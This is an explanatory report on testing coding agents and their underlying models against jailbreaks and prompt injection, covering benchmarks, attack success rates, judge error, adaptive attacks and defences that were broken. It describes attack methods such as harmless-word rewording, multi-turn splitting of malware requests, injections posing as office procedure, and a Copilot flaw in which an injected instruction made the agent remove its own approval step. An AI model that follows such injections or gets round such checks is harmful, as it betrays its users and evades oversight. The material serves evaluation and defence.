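# Testing foundation models for jailbreak resistance before coding agents are deployed, and repeating the tests

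## The model, the coding agent and the release pipeline

A coding agent is a system in which a language model does software work over many steps, such as planning, editing files and running commands. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The language model is called the foundation model, or underlying model. Its developer has trained it on large amounts of text and code, then tuned it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Some writers use "foundation model" only for the model before that tuning, but agent builders and the tests both use the tuned version. The scaffold is everything around the model: the system prompt, the tools, the control loop, the memory and the permission settings.

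A program that can write and run code is useful to people who want malware, so developers train their models to refuse to write it. A jailbreak is an input from the user that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Testers can try jailbreaks on the model by itself, before anyone has built an agent on it, or on the finished agent. The agent often complies with requests that the model alone refuses, and the results of either test can go out of date when somebody changes the model or the scaffold.

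### One request, step by step

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes Ark, a teaching agent of 1,471 lines of Python whose main loop takes up 18 of them. One of its test tasks is a small web shop with an off-by-one error in the code that splits the product catalogue into pages. A typical run on such a task goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a text, the context. It opens with the system prompt, the builder's standing instructions: what role the model has, which tools it may request, what format its replies must take. The user's message follows ("fix the page count"), then any instruction file that the project itself contains, then a record of the steps so far.
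2. The model returns text: a line of reasoning and a request for one tool, for instance to list the files. The model itself touches nothing on the computer.
3. The scaffold checks the request and runs the tool. Ark does this inside a temporary copy of the project.
4. The scaffold records the result and sends the model a new context that includes it. A model retains nothing between calls, so Ark resends the system prompt and the last four steps every time.
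5. The model asks to read the catalogue file, receives its contents, and returns a patch that corrects the error.
6. Ark checks the patch, shows it to the user, applies it once the user approves, and runs the project's tests.

Running on gpt-5.4-mini, a commercial model, Ark fixed the pagination error in 18 seconds with six tool calls.

The user's request, the builder's rules and the contents of the files all reach the model as a single text. In a taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security problems of such systems to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The protections are mostly in the scaffold. The temporary copy, the list of five tools, the fixed test command and the user-approval step are ordinary code, so testing the model alone does not test them.

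Scaffolds also differ widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found between zero and 37 tools that the model can call, and control loops that ranged from a fixed sequence of stages to a search over many candidate solutions. This variation makes it hard to compare agents that run on different companies' models, because a difference in behaviour may come from the model or the scaffold. Rombaut finds this problem in earlier studies of how coding agents work.

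### Three objects of testing

A tester can attack the model alone, the model with its safeguards, or the complete agent. A safeguard is a protection outside the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), such as a classifier that blocks inputs, outputs or actions.

| Object | What the attack meets | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The weights, with no filter in front or behind | The weights themselves, or access to a hosted model with its filters off |
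| Model with safeguards | The hosted model as customers get it | An account with the host |
| Complete agent | Model, safeguards and scaffold, at work on files | The agent program and an isolated machine to run it on |

The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its guidance on the EU's AI Act. Under that guidance, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and an agent will typically be a system with a general-purpose model inside it.

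The company that builds the agent is often not the one that trained the model. NIST describes the usual arrangement, in which a few foundation models support many applications, and the model's developer either publishes the weights or sells access through an API (an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the hosted model). Ark, for example, was built by a university researcher in Brazil, who first ran it on two open-weight Qwen models, found that they often broke the required reply format, and moved to gpt-5.4-mini. A configuration file names the provider and the model, so an agent's builder can replace the model, the part that refuses requests, by editing a line or two. Other agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, come from the model's own developer.

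These arrangements determine what each party can test. The model developer has the weights and can switch its own safeguards on and off, so it can test the first two objects at will, and the third if it also makes an agent. An agent builder that rents a model can test its own agent thoroughly but can reach the model only through the API, where a refusal may come from the weights or from a filter, often with no sign of which. A builder that downloads the weights doesn't have this problem and can test the bare model for as long as it likes. Outside evaluators (government institutes, universities, security firms) have the same access as any customer unless the developer grants them more. What they can learn about an agent depends on what its builder publishes. The source code of Codex, OpenCode and Aider is open, but the builders of Claude Code and Cursor do not disclose their implementations,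 as Valente notes.

An agent builder therefore relies on refusal training that it did not do and mostly cannot inspect. NIST warns that weaknesses in a foundation model can pass to everything built on it, and that each application may add its own. It is unsettled what the model's developer should tell the builder. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, asked the public what documentation or data from model developers would help agent providers assess threats. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also lists controls in the model separately from controls in the agent system, such as restrictions on tools.

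### Jailbreaks, injections and insecure code

Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, an indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a file or a web page. For example, a user might ask only for a bug fix, but the web shop's code could include a stranger's file with a line telling coding assistants to send the project's passwords to an outside address. CAISI, which also calls this attack "agent hijacking", lists code repositories, emails and websites among the sources that expose agents to it.

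*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from instruction injection by whether the person has authority to instruct the agent. According to the paper, a jailbreaking user is entitled to give the agent orders but asks for something no user is allowed to have, whereas someone who injects an instruction is not entitled to give orders, even harmless ones.

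People confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections partly because the two terms classify attacks differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, points out that a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by how it works. In a related attack, direct prompt injection, the user overrides the application's own rules, for example by making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. Such a recommendation isn't dangerous, and no safety training forbids it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that an agent secure against jailbreaks may still be open to direct injection.

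Similarly, a score on a jailbreak test doesn't estimate how well an agent resists indirect injection, or vice versa, because the two tests check different behavior. A jailbreak test puts a forbidden request in the user's message and checks whether the system complies. An injection test puts an innocent request in the user's message and a foreign instruction in a file, and checks whether the agent carries out the foreign instruction. One of the injected tasks that CAISI has used is to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. A model has no reason to refuse that task because of its content, since a user might normally ask for it. A model could therefore refuse every malicious request in a jailbreak test and still follow an instruction planted in a file. It is also possible for an agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a file but write malware for a user who asks persuasively.

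Testing an agent's ordinary code for security flaws is different from testing its jailbreak resistance, and involves no attacker. Young and Moody (2026) distinguish refusal tests from vulnerability tests in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. In a refusal test, evaluators send requests for malicious software and record whether the model declines. In a vulnerability test, they assign routine programming tasks and audit the resulting code for exploitable bugs. Young and Moody report that several benchmarks described as "code security" test only for vulnerabilities, so a benchmark's label doesn't reliably show whether it measures jailbreak resistance.

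A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test but be useless for work. A test of jailbreak resistance is therefore more informative if it also counts false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests. For example, a model may refuse when someone who has to remove a known virus asks how it spreads.

### How testers count successes

Testers use fixed test sets and adaptive attacks. A fixed test set is a list of attack prompts or tasks that stays the same across model versions, so testers can compare the versions. An adaptive attack is one that the tester, or a program, revises in response to the target's answers or defences, which is closer to what a determined attacker does. In both cases, a judge decides whether an output counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple program that looks for certain words, or another language model.

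Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. They can also calculate it per task, counting a task as a success if any attack on it succeeds. Suppose a tester attacks an agent five times on each of 20 tasks, for 100 attempts in all. All five attacks succeed on two tasks, and one attack succeeds on each of two others, making 12 successes. The ASR is 12% per attempt and 20% per task (4 of 20). If 12 attacks also succeed against the next version of the agent, but each on a different task, the per-attempt rate is still 12% while the per-task rate triples to 60%. A tester who tracked only the per-attempt rate would miss this change.

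CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes five injection tasks tried against an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate against the same agent rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which rises quickly with *K* even when *p* is small.

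Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first took the best of 392 responses to each prompt, as picked by a scoring model, and the second took a single response. A prompt that works one time in a hundred would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the figures can't be used to tell which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues add that published ASRs generally count attack goals met, not individual attacks that succeeded, and that many papers do not define the rate clearly.

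Judges also introduce error. In an example from the same paper, jailbreaks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But it too often passes harmful answers from one system and too often flags harmless answers from the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This matters for repeated tests as well as rankings, because a new model version may phrase its refusals differently and cause the judge to make different mistakes.

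### The release pipeline and what can change

Most software teams release through a CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) pipeline. When a programmer submits a change, a server automatically builds the program and runs the tests, and if they pass, the new version can go to users. One purpose of the tests is to catch regressions, in which a change removes a property the earlier version had. If the pagination fix stopped the shop from sorting its products by price, an existing test for sorting would reveal the regression. A release gate is a rule that stops a release when a test result crosses a set threshold.

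A change can also destroy a model's jailbreak resistance, so a team can add an attack test to the same pipeline. A sorting test normally passes or fails, but a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. The threshold for release should therefore be a rate over many attempts, such as "no release if more than 3% of 500 attempts succeed", and what counts as an attempt and the judge that scores it should stay the same each time. How often to run the test depends partly on cost.

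This scheme can miss changes to the model, because an agent builder's pipeline starts when the builder changes something, and the host may change the model without any edit to the builder's code. It helps to use a snapshot, which is a dated, unchanging version of a model that a team can name in its configuration and test again. If the team uses an undated model name instead, the host may point that name to new weights at any time. The table lists the parts that can change after the first test, who usually changes them, and which earlier results then need checking.

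| What changes | Who changes it | Results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer, by further training | All three objects |
| Snapshot | Agent builder, or the host behind an undated name | All three objects |
| Safeguards | Model developer, host or agent builder | Model with safeguards; agent |
| Hosting | Agent builder, by moving to another provider or its own machines | Model with safeguards; agent; also the model alone if the new host compresses the weights |
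| System prompt | Agent builder | Agent |
| Tools | Agent builder, or a user who installs extensions | Agent |
| Scaffold code | Agent builder | Agent |
| Permission defaults | Agent builder | Agent |

Many of these changes do not look like security decisions at the time. Ark's system prompt grew from 13 lines to 33 during development, and one addition was a response to the model patching files it had not read. Permissions can also change while the agent is in use. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that meant an injected instruction could make the agent edit its own settings, after which its tools ran without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Testers who used the permissions the agent shipped with would have learned little about how it behaved after that edit.

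## Testing the model alone with fixed prompt sets

To test a model by itself, a tester sends it a list of forbidden requests and counts how many it fulfils. Two teams testing the same model this way can report refusal rates tens of percentage points apart because they chose different requests, collected a different number of answers or used a different judge.

### The procedure

1. Choose the forbidden behaviours. For a coding model these might include ransomware, keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and tools that flood a server until it stops responding. The tester also needs a written rule for what counts as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues checked 160 "harmful" prompts that another team had based on companies' usage policies, and found that many broke no policy, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities,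 they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Prompts like these raise the ASR of a model that has done nothing wrong.
2. Write the prompts, or take them from a published set. The same behaviour can appear as a one-line request, a detailed specification or a half-written program for the model to finish.
3. Apply known jailbreaks to each prompt, and keep the plain version as a baseline. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, sort eleven methods into three classes: templates that wrap the request in a fictional scene or a piece of code, rewritings that disguise it (in a cipher, say, or a rarely used language), and prompts that a second language model composes.
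4. Fix the snapshot and the sampling settings. A model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The system prompt and the maximum length of an answer also have to stay the same.
5. Collect several answers to each prompt, and the same number for plain prompts as for jailbroken ones. Chouldechova's team sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, took 50 answers to each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The original study had reported 31% for plain prompts with one answer each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries.
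6. Have the same judge score every answer.
7. Report the ASR beside the rate of false refusals on matched harmless requests. The match for a keylogger might be a function that records keyboard shortcuts inside the user's own text editor. If a new snapshot cuts the ASR from 12% to 4% while false refusals rise from 3% to 20%, the model may simply have become more reluctant to help anyone.

### How the method took shape

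In 2023 Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a set of 520 short handwritten prompts about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, with a paper on automated jailbreaks. Other researchers then adopted AdvBench as a general test of refusal. According to Young and Moody, the models of the time refused nearly all the plain prompts, but adding strings of characters generated by an optimisation program raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 80% on some models. Zou's team could judge answers with a program that looked for set phrases. This method takes little compute and is consistent, but it can count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even gibberish.

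Three benchmarks from 2024 address different weaknesses in this approach. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) provides 400 test requests in labelled categories and a language model fine-tuned as a judge, so researchers can compare attacks and defences using the same requests and scoring. JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) pairs 100 forbidden behaviours with 100 harmless ones and includes 300 human-labelled examples for checking the judge. StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues) addresses "empty jailbreaks", in which the model doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful. Its fine-tuned judge scores the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1.

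Later work has kept this basic design and corrected parts of it. One problem was that existing prompt sets had few prompts relevant to testing a coding model. For example, only about ten of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours concern malware or hacking, and only 129 of AdvBench's prompts ask for a program. Researchers therefore built sets specifically for malicious code.

### Thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts

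Young and Moody searched five databases up to May 2026 for public prompt sets that test whether a model refuses to write malicious software. They kept thirteen, released between 2023 and 2025. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Set | Prompts | How its builders made the prompts | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520, of which 129 ask for code | By hand | Builders' own decision |
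| CyberSecEval 1–3 (2023–24) | 1,000 in version 1 | Templates and a language model | Language-model judge |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 | By hand, with templates | Not reported |
| RedCode (2024) | 4,210 | By hand, with code to execute | Scripts that check what the code did |
| MCGTest (2024) | 406 | From GitHub projects and existing examples | Origin of the example |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100, of which about 10 concern malware | By hand, partly from AdvBench and HarmBench | Language-model judge, with 300 human labels |
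| CySecBench (2025) | 12,662 | With language models | Automated classifier |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 3,520 | 320 by hand, each in 11 jailbreaks | Language-model judges, checked on 300 answers |
| CIRCLE (2025) | 1,260 | By hand | Record of what the code did |
| MOCHA (2025) | 1,821 single-turn, 5,430 jailbroken, 3,601 multi-turn | With a language model and spot checks | Automated classifier |
| ASTRA (2025) | 1,995 | With a knowledge graph and several language models | Not reported |
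| Scam2Prompt (2025) | 1,559 | With a language model and lists of scam sites | Lists of scam sites |
| JAWS-Bench (2025) | 464 | By hand, by reuse and with a language model | Four-stage automated judge |

Results depend heavily on what the prompts ask for. The 11 models tested with RMCBench refused 28.71% of its prompts overall. They refused 40.36% of requests in plain language but only 11.52% of requests to complete, translate or modify existing code. The lower figure is more relevant to a coding agent, which mostly works on existing code.

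MOCHA splits a malicious goal into harmless-looking requests over several turns of conversation. Across the twenty models tested, average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open ones. The largest gap produced by the multi-turn prompts was 54.1 points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

The Scam2Prompt prompts are ordinary developer requests with no malicious intent. Scam2Prompt checks whether the resulting code contains the address of a known scam site, which happened in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Because a model has no reason to refuse these requests, the rate measures how often it harms an innocent user and gives little evidence of its willingness to help an attacker.

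Young and Moody did not average refusal rates across the thirteen sets because the average would have no clear meaning. They point out that refusal rates of 80% on both MalwareBench and CySecBench do not necessarily measure the same thing. They recommend reporting how many prompts in each set are plain, jailbroken, original or paraphrased.

They also found that none of the thirteen sets reports Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. Kappa is a measure of how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is

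κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the average agreement between pairs of raters and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if they labelled at random in the same overall proportions.

Suppose three people label ten answers as refusal or compliance. They all call seven answers refusals and one compliance, and they split two to one in favour of refusal on the other two. Pairs of raters agree 86.7% of the time. But 25 of the 30 labels are "refusal", so random labelling would give agreement of (25/30)² + (5/30)², or 72.2%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.867 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or about 0.52. If the labels had been evenly split, the same 86.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.73. Raw agreement therefore overstates the labels' reliability when a model refuses most requests, as a well-trained one should.

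The missing statistic is a bigger problem for some sets than for others. RedCode's scripts run the code and check the result, so there is no disagreement between raters to measure. Where a language model or a few researchers decided what counted as a refusal, a reader can't tell how many labels another rater would have changed. Young and Moody recommend using a panel of judges from different companies and reporting kappa with its confidence interval. They disclose that their own companion dataset uses such a panel, which gives them an interest in the recommendation.

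### Questions about malware and requests for malware

Someone can ask a model how ransomware spreads or ask it to write ransomware. Young and Moody treat these as different tests because models built for coding respond to them differently. The thirteen coding models they tested refused nearly all the requests for information but far fewer of the matching requests for working code. The difference in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures come from their own unpublished companion study, so outsiders cannot yet check its prompts or scoring.

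If models refuse requests for code less often than requests for information, the mix of prompts can determine the result. A model that refuses 95% of information requests and 45% of code requests would refuse 85% of a set in which four prompts out of five ask for information, but only 55% of a set with the opposite mix. An agent builder who saw only the 85% would overestimate how often the model refuses code requests. Testers should therefore score the two kinds of prompt separately, and the code score matters more for a coding agent.

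### MalwareBench

MalwareBench, built by Li and colleagues, tests models on requests for working code, both with and without jailbreaks. Experts wrote 320 requests across six purposes, such as stealing information or damaging a system, and 29 finer categories. Rewriting each request with eleven jailbreak methods gave 3,520 prompts. The team ran them on 29 models, from a 350-million-parameter code generator to DeepSeek-R1, with one answer per prompt and a temperature of 0.9. All of these models, including a preview of OpenAI's o1, are now several generations old, so the results are evidence about the testing method and not about current models.

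According to the paper's abstract, the average refusal rate was 60.93% for plain requests and 39.92% for jailbroken ones. The results table gives 49.65% for jailbroken requests, which matches the paper's statement that about half of the attempts succeeded. The paper lists plain-request results for only twelve of the 29 models, so the two averages cover different sets of models. Those twelve refused 61% of plain requests and, by the table's figures, about 53% of jailbroken ones. If the same judges scored both, the drop is about eight points, not the 21 implied by the abstract's figures.

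Results for each jailbreak method are more useful than an average over all of them, because a small average drop in refusals can hide methods that work well. The most effective method replaced the suspicious words with harmless ones, and the models refused only 32% of those prompts. Some methods backfired, with the models refusing 73% of prompts in a cipher and 72% of prompts that opened with examples of a model complying. Llama 3.3 refused more often with jailbreaks (40%) than without (25%), but an attacker would pick a method that works.

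The rewording method can also turn a harmful request into one that may be legitimate. In the paper's example, a request to send a network's users to malicious websites became a request to send them to different websites. An administrator might legitimately want to do this, so a model that answers the reworded request may not have failed.

Wording also affected how often the models refused plain requests. They refused 67% of detailed requests but only 47% of vague ones, so a prompt set of detailed requests would make the same models look safer.

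MalwareBench also illustrates how much the choice of judge can matter. Li and colleagues had three language models score the same answers, and checked each model against 300 answers that experts had labelled.

| Judge | Average refusal rate | Matched the experts | Missed compliance | Mistook refusal for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.05% | 89.67% | 7.33% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.20% | 74.00% | 24.67% | 1.33% |
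| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.68% | 87.00% | 3.00% | 10.00% |

The choice of judge moved the average by more than 22 points, more than the jailbreaks did, and changed the ranking of the models. With GPT-4o as the judge, CodeLlama 7B had a higher refusal rate than StarCoder (47% against 32%), but with GPT-4o-mini it had a lower one (59% against 74%).

The expert labels allow a rough correction. GPT-4o-mini missed compliance in 24.67% of the labelled answers and wrongly reported it in 1.33%, so it overstated refusals by about 23 points. If the 300 labelled answers are typical of the rest, subtracting that error gives a refusal rate of about 40%. The same correction gives 41% for GPT-4o and 48% for Llama, which removes most of the gap between their estimates.

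### What judge errors do to the success rate

A tester also has to decide whether a useless answer counts as a success. CodeGen, the smallest model in MalwareBench, seldom understood the prompt and often produced irrelevant code. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success, the jailbreaks had an ASR of 45% against CodeGen and 39% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Li and colleagues also scored the quality of each answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (complete working code), and their averages imply that CodeGen's answers scored about 1.3 when it didn't refuse, and Claude's about 3.4. Claude's answers were therefore much more useful to an attacker, although it refused more often.

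Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge error on the ASR. Let *a* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one answer per prompt, the expected result is

ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a model whose true rate is 5% has a measured ASR of 14%. If the developer improves the model until the true rate is 1%, the measured ASR falls only to 10.8%, because nearly all the remaining "successes" are the judge's mistakes. Judge error therefore makes up a larger share of the measured ASR as the model improves. A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for *a*, but those rates must be measured on the same model's answers to the same kind of attack.

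If a prompt counts as broken when any of its answers is flagged, collecting more answers per prompt makes a false positive more likely. With 50 answers per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of refusals, independently each time, would give a model that always refuses an attack success rate (ASR) of about 64%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most direct check of judges' errors so far. Researchers in Munich and Montreal took 100 HarmBench requests and ran five kinds of attack, including plain repetition, on four open-weight models. They kept the answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. They then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Most did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain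 requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as unsafe. The researchers left out the answers it considered safe, most of which were obvious refusals that any judge would recognise, so the result doesn't mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. The flagged answers still determine the ASR, since every reported success is one of them.

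It is unclear how many of the 6,642 flagged answers were really harmful. The paper gives the number as 1,437 and the share as 78%, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. It also reports fewer answers as the human scores rose from harmless to harmful, which fits the lower figure. The human raters used a broad definition of harmful that included partial compliance and malicious code that wouldn't run.

The team corrected each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful, so the judge has thousands of chances to make a mistake. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed, because precision is measured only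 on flagged answers.

On several behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but still differed from the human labels. A panel of language models could therefore have a high kappa and be wrong, so the panel that Young and Moody recommend would still need a sample of human labels. That sample should include answers from each new snapshot, because a judge's error rate can vary between models. Chouldechova's team cite Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model that had its own way of responding safely. Two judges often mistook its safe responses for compliance, though they rarely made that error with other models.

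The Munich and Montreal team also released two datasets that correct HarmBench. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 sampled behaviours on which judges did best. This raised average judge accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The smaller set is easier to score, but it may omit subtle harms that matter more than the ones it keeps. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. A team can use it to test a new judge before relying on it.

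### What a fixed set can show

If the settings and judge stay the same, a fixed prompt set can show whether a new snapshot resists the attacks in the set better or worse than the previous one. Comparing results prompt by prompt is most informative, since equal totals can hide losses in one category and gains in another.

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different studies are hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates must measure the same thing, with the same kinds of goals, attacker and number of tries, and that each study must measure it accurately. They recommend that testers publish the judge's error rates separately for each model and each jailbreak. Published studies rarely do this, so an agent builder choosing between two models should test both with its own prompt set instead of relying on published scores.

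A fixed set cannot show how a model will respond to attacks outside the set. In MalwareBench, Li and colleagues found that a 2024 version of GPT-4o refused every prompt that used examples of compliance but only 34% of those with harmless rewording. Since complete resistance to one known method did not protect the model from another, it is no evidence of protection against an unpublished method. Li and colleagues also left out attacks that use a model's weights and some of the more complex attacks that do not use them. A real attacker can choose any of these and revise the attack after each refusal.

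Public sets are also open to contamination, because a developer may train a model on the test prompts, either deliberately or because they were in text from the web. Young and Moody list all thirteen sets as open to download. JailbreakBench borrows from AdvBench and HarmBench, and JAWS-Bench borrows from RMCBench, so training on one set can raise the score on another.

Such training can bring real improvement. Fine-tuning models on prompts withheld from MOCHA's public release raised refusal rates by up to 36% on MOCHA's own test prompts and up to 32.4% on other benchmarks. A higher score on a public set could therefore mean broader resistance or only familiarity with the prompts. To find out which, a tester can write a private set that covers the same behaviours in new words. If the public score improves and the private one doesn't, familiarity is the more likely explanation. The private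 set will become less useful if the tester runs it on hosted models, because each host receives a copy of the prompts.

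## Testing with attacks that adapt and repeat

A model can resist every prompt in a fixed set and still fail against an attacker who can revise a prompt a few dozen times. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 80 office and travel scenarios containing a standard injected instruction. The standard injection never worked, but a program that repeatedly rewrote it in response to the agent's behaviour found a working version in 75% of the scenarios, after a median of 58 tries.

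Both results are correct, because a fixed set tests only known attacks and an attacker can look for new ones.

### How an adaptive test works

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how close the target came to complying, selects the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. The methods differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates.

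In an automated search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts. In the search that Nasr's team built, a second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish near misses from other failures, and the search would become guesswork. The search keeps a varied pool of good candidates and stops after 800 queries per scenario.

A trained attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns which attacks work. Nasr's team used a model without safety training, gave it 32 sessions of five rounds on each test item, and rewarded it for successful attacks. Against one defence, it failed at first, found a few partial successes about midway through training, and then quickly refined them into a working attack. A tester with a smaller budget would have stopped too early and wrongly concluded that the defence was sound.

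People can run the same loop by hand. An expert red team is a small group hired to break a system, a competition opens the task to anyone for prize money, and a bounty programme pays outsiders for each weakness they report. Nasr's team held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attacked 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and for each scenario at least one person succeeded. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, but the other two scored below the program, so much of the human advantage came from having many people with different ideas.

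The attacker's access to the model also matters. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input make a forbidden answer more likely. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the final text, but some interfaces also return the probabilities behind each answer. An attacker can use these to detect small progress that a refusal alone would not reveal.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

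Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used these methods on twelve published defences. Reported attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, and Data Sentinel reportedly missed almost no attacks.

The table gives the attack success rates that Nasr's team measured. In the AgentDojo rows, a scenario counts as a success if the search found at least one working injection. The agent in those rows ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except where the defence is itself a model.

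| Defence | How it works | Fixed AgentDojo attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained to ignore injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
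| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |
| StruQ | Model trained to ignore injections | Other benchmark | Every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Other benchmark | Every case tested |
| RPO | Protective text added to the prompt | Other benchmark | 98% |
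| Circuit Breakers | Model trained to resist jailbreaks | Other benchmark | 100% |

Only the last two defences target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, so the paper provides much broader evidence about injection than about users who ask for malware. The benchmarks also differ, and Nasr's team warn against ranking the defences by these figures.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% with no defence to 39%. Protect AI caused the same drop and still let 90% of attacks through. The filters had trouble because many successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure, presenting the attacker's step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to stop such text would also stop a lot of real email.

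Some attackers had information that an ordinary customer would not have. The search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, and the trained attacker was given the methods section of each defence's paper. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search reached a 76% success rate even with no knowledge of the defence, and 95% with the paper and code. The competitors, who did not know whether a defence was present, also broke every defence they faced.

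Nasr's team left out one family of injection defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. These defences would have blocked the team's attack in most of the chosen scenarios, because the agent reads the injected text too late for it to change the plan. The twelve results therefore don't show that every defence fails. However, the team adds that such designs suit only some tasks, and a fixed plan doesn't protect against a user who asks for something forbidden at the start.

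### Attackers built for coding systems

Researchers have also built automated attackers specifically for coding systems. RedCodeAgent, which Guo, Xie and colleagues published in 2025, is an agent that chooses among known jailbreak methods and tools for rewriting code, tries them on the target, and records what worked on similar requests. It also runs the target's code in an isolated environment to see what the code does, so the result depends less on a judge's reading of the text. Guo's team tested it on several coding agents and reported more successes and fewer refusals than with existing jailbreak methods used alone. They also found weaknesses in two commercial assistants, Cursor and Codeium.

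In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 tournament, five university teams worked to make a coding model supplied by Amazon safer, and five others built automated attackers that questioned those models over several turns. The scoring included how useful the defended models remained, so a team could not win by making its model refuse everything. A team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders and one from Purdue University among the attackers. Unlike testing with a fixed set of attacks, this format lets both sides improve in response to each other. However, it produces a ranking of the entrants, which an agent builder can't convert into a success rate for a different product.

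### What a single-attempt rate predicts

Many attackers can try again after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the single-attempt success rate. This formula usually overestimates the chance of success against a real system.

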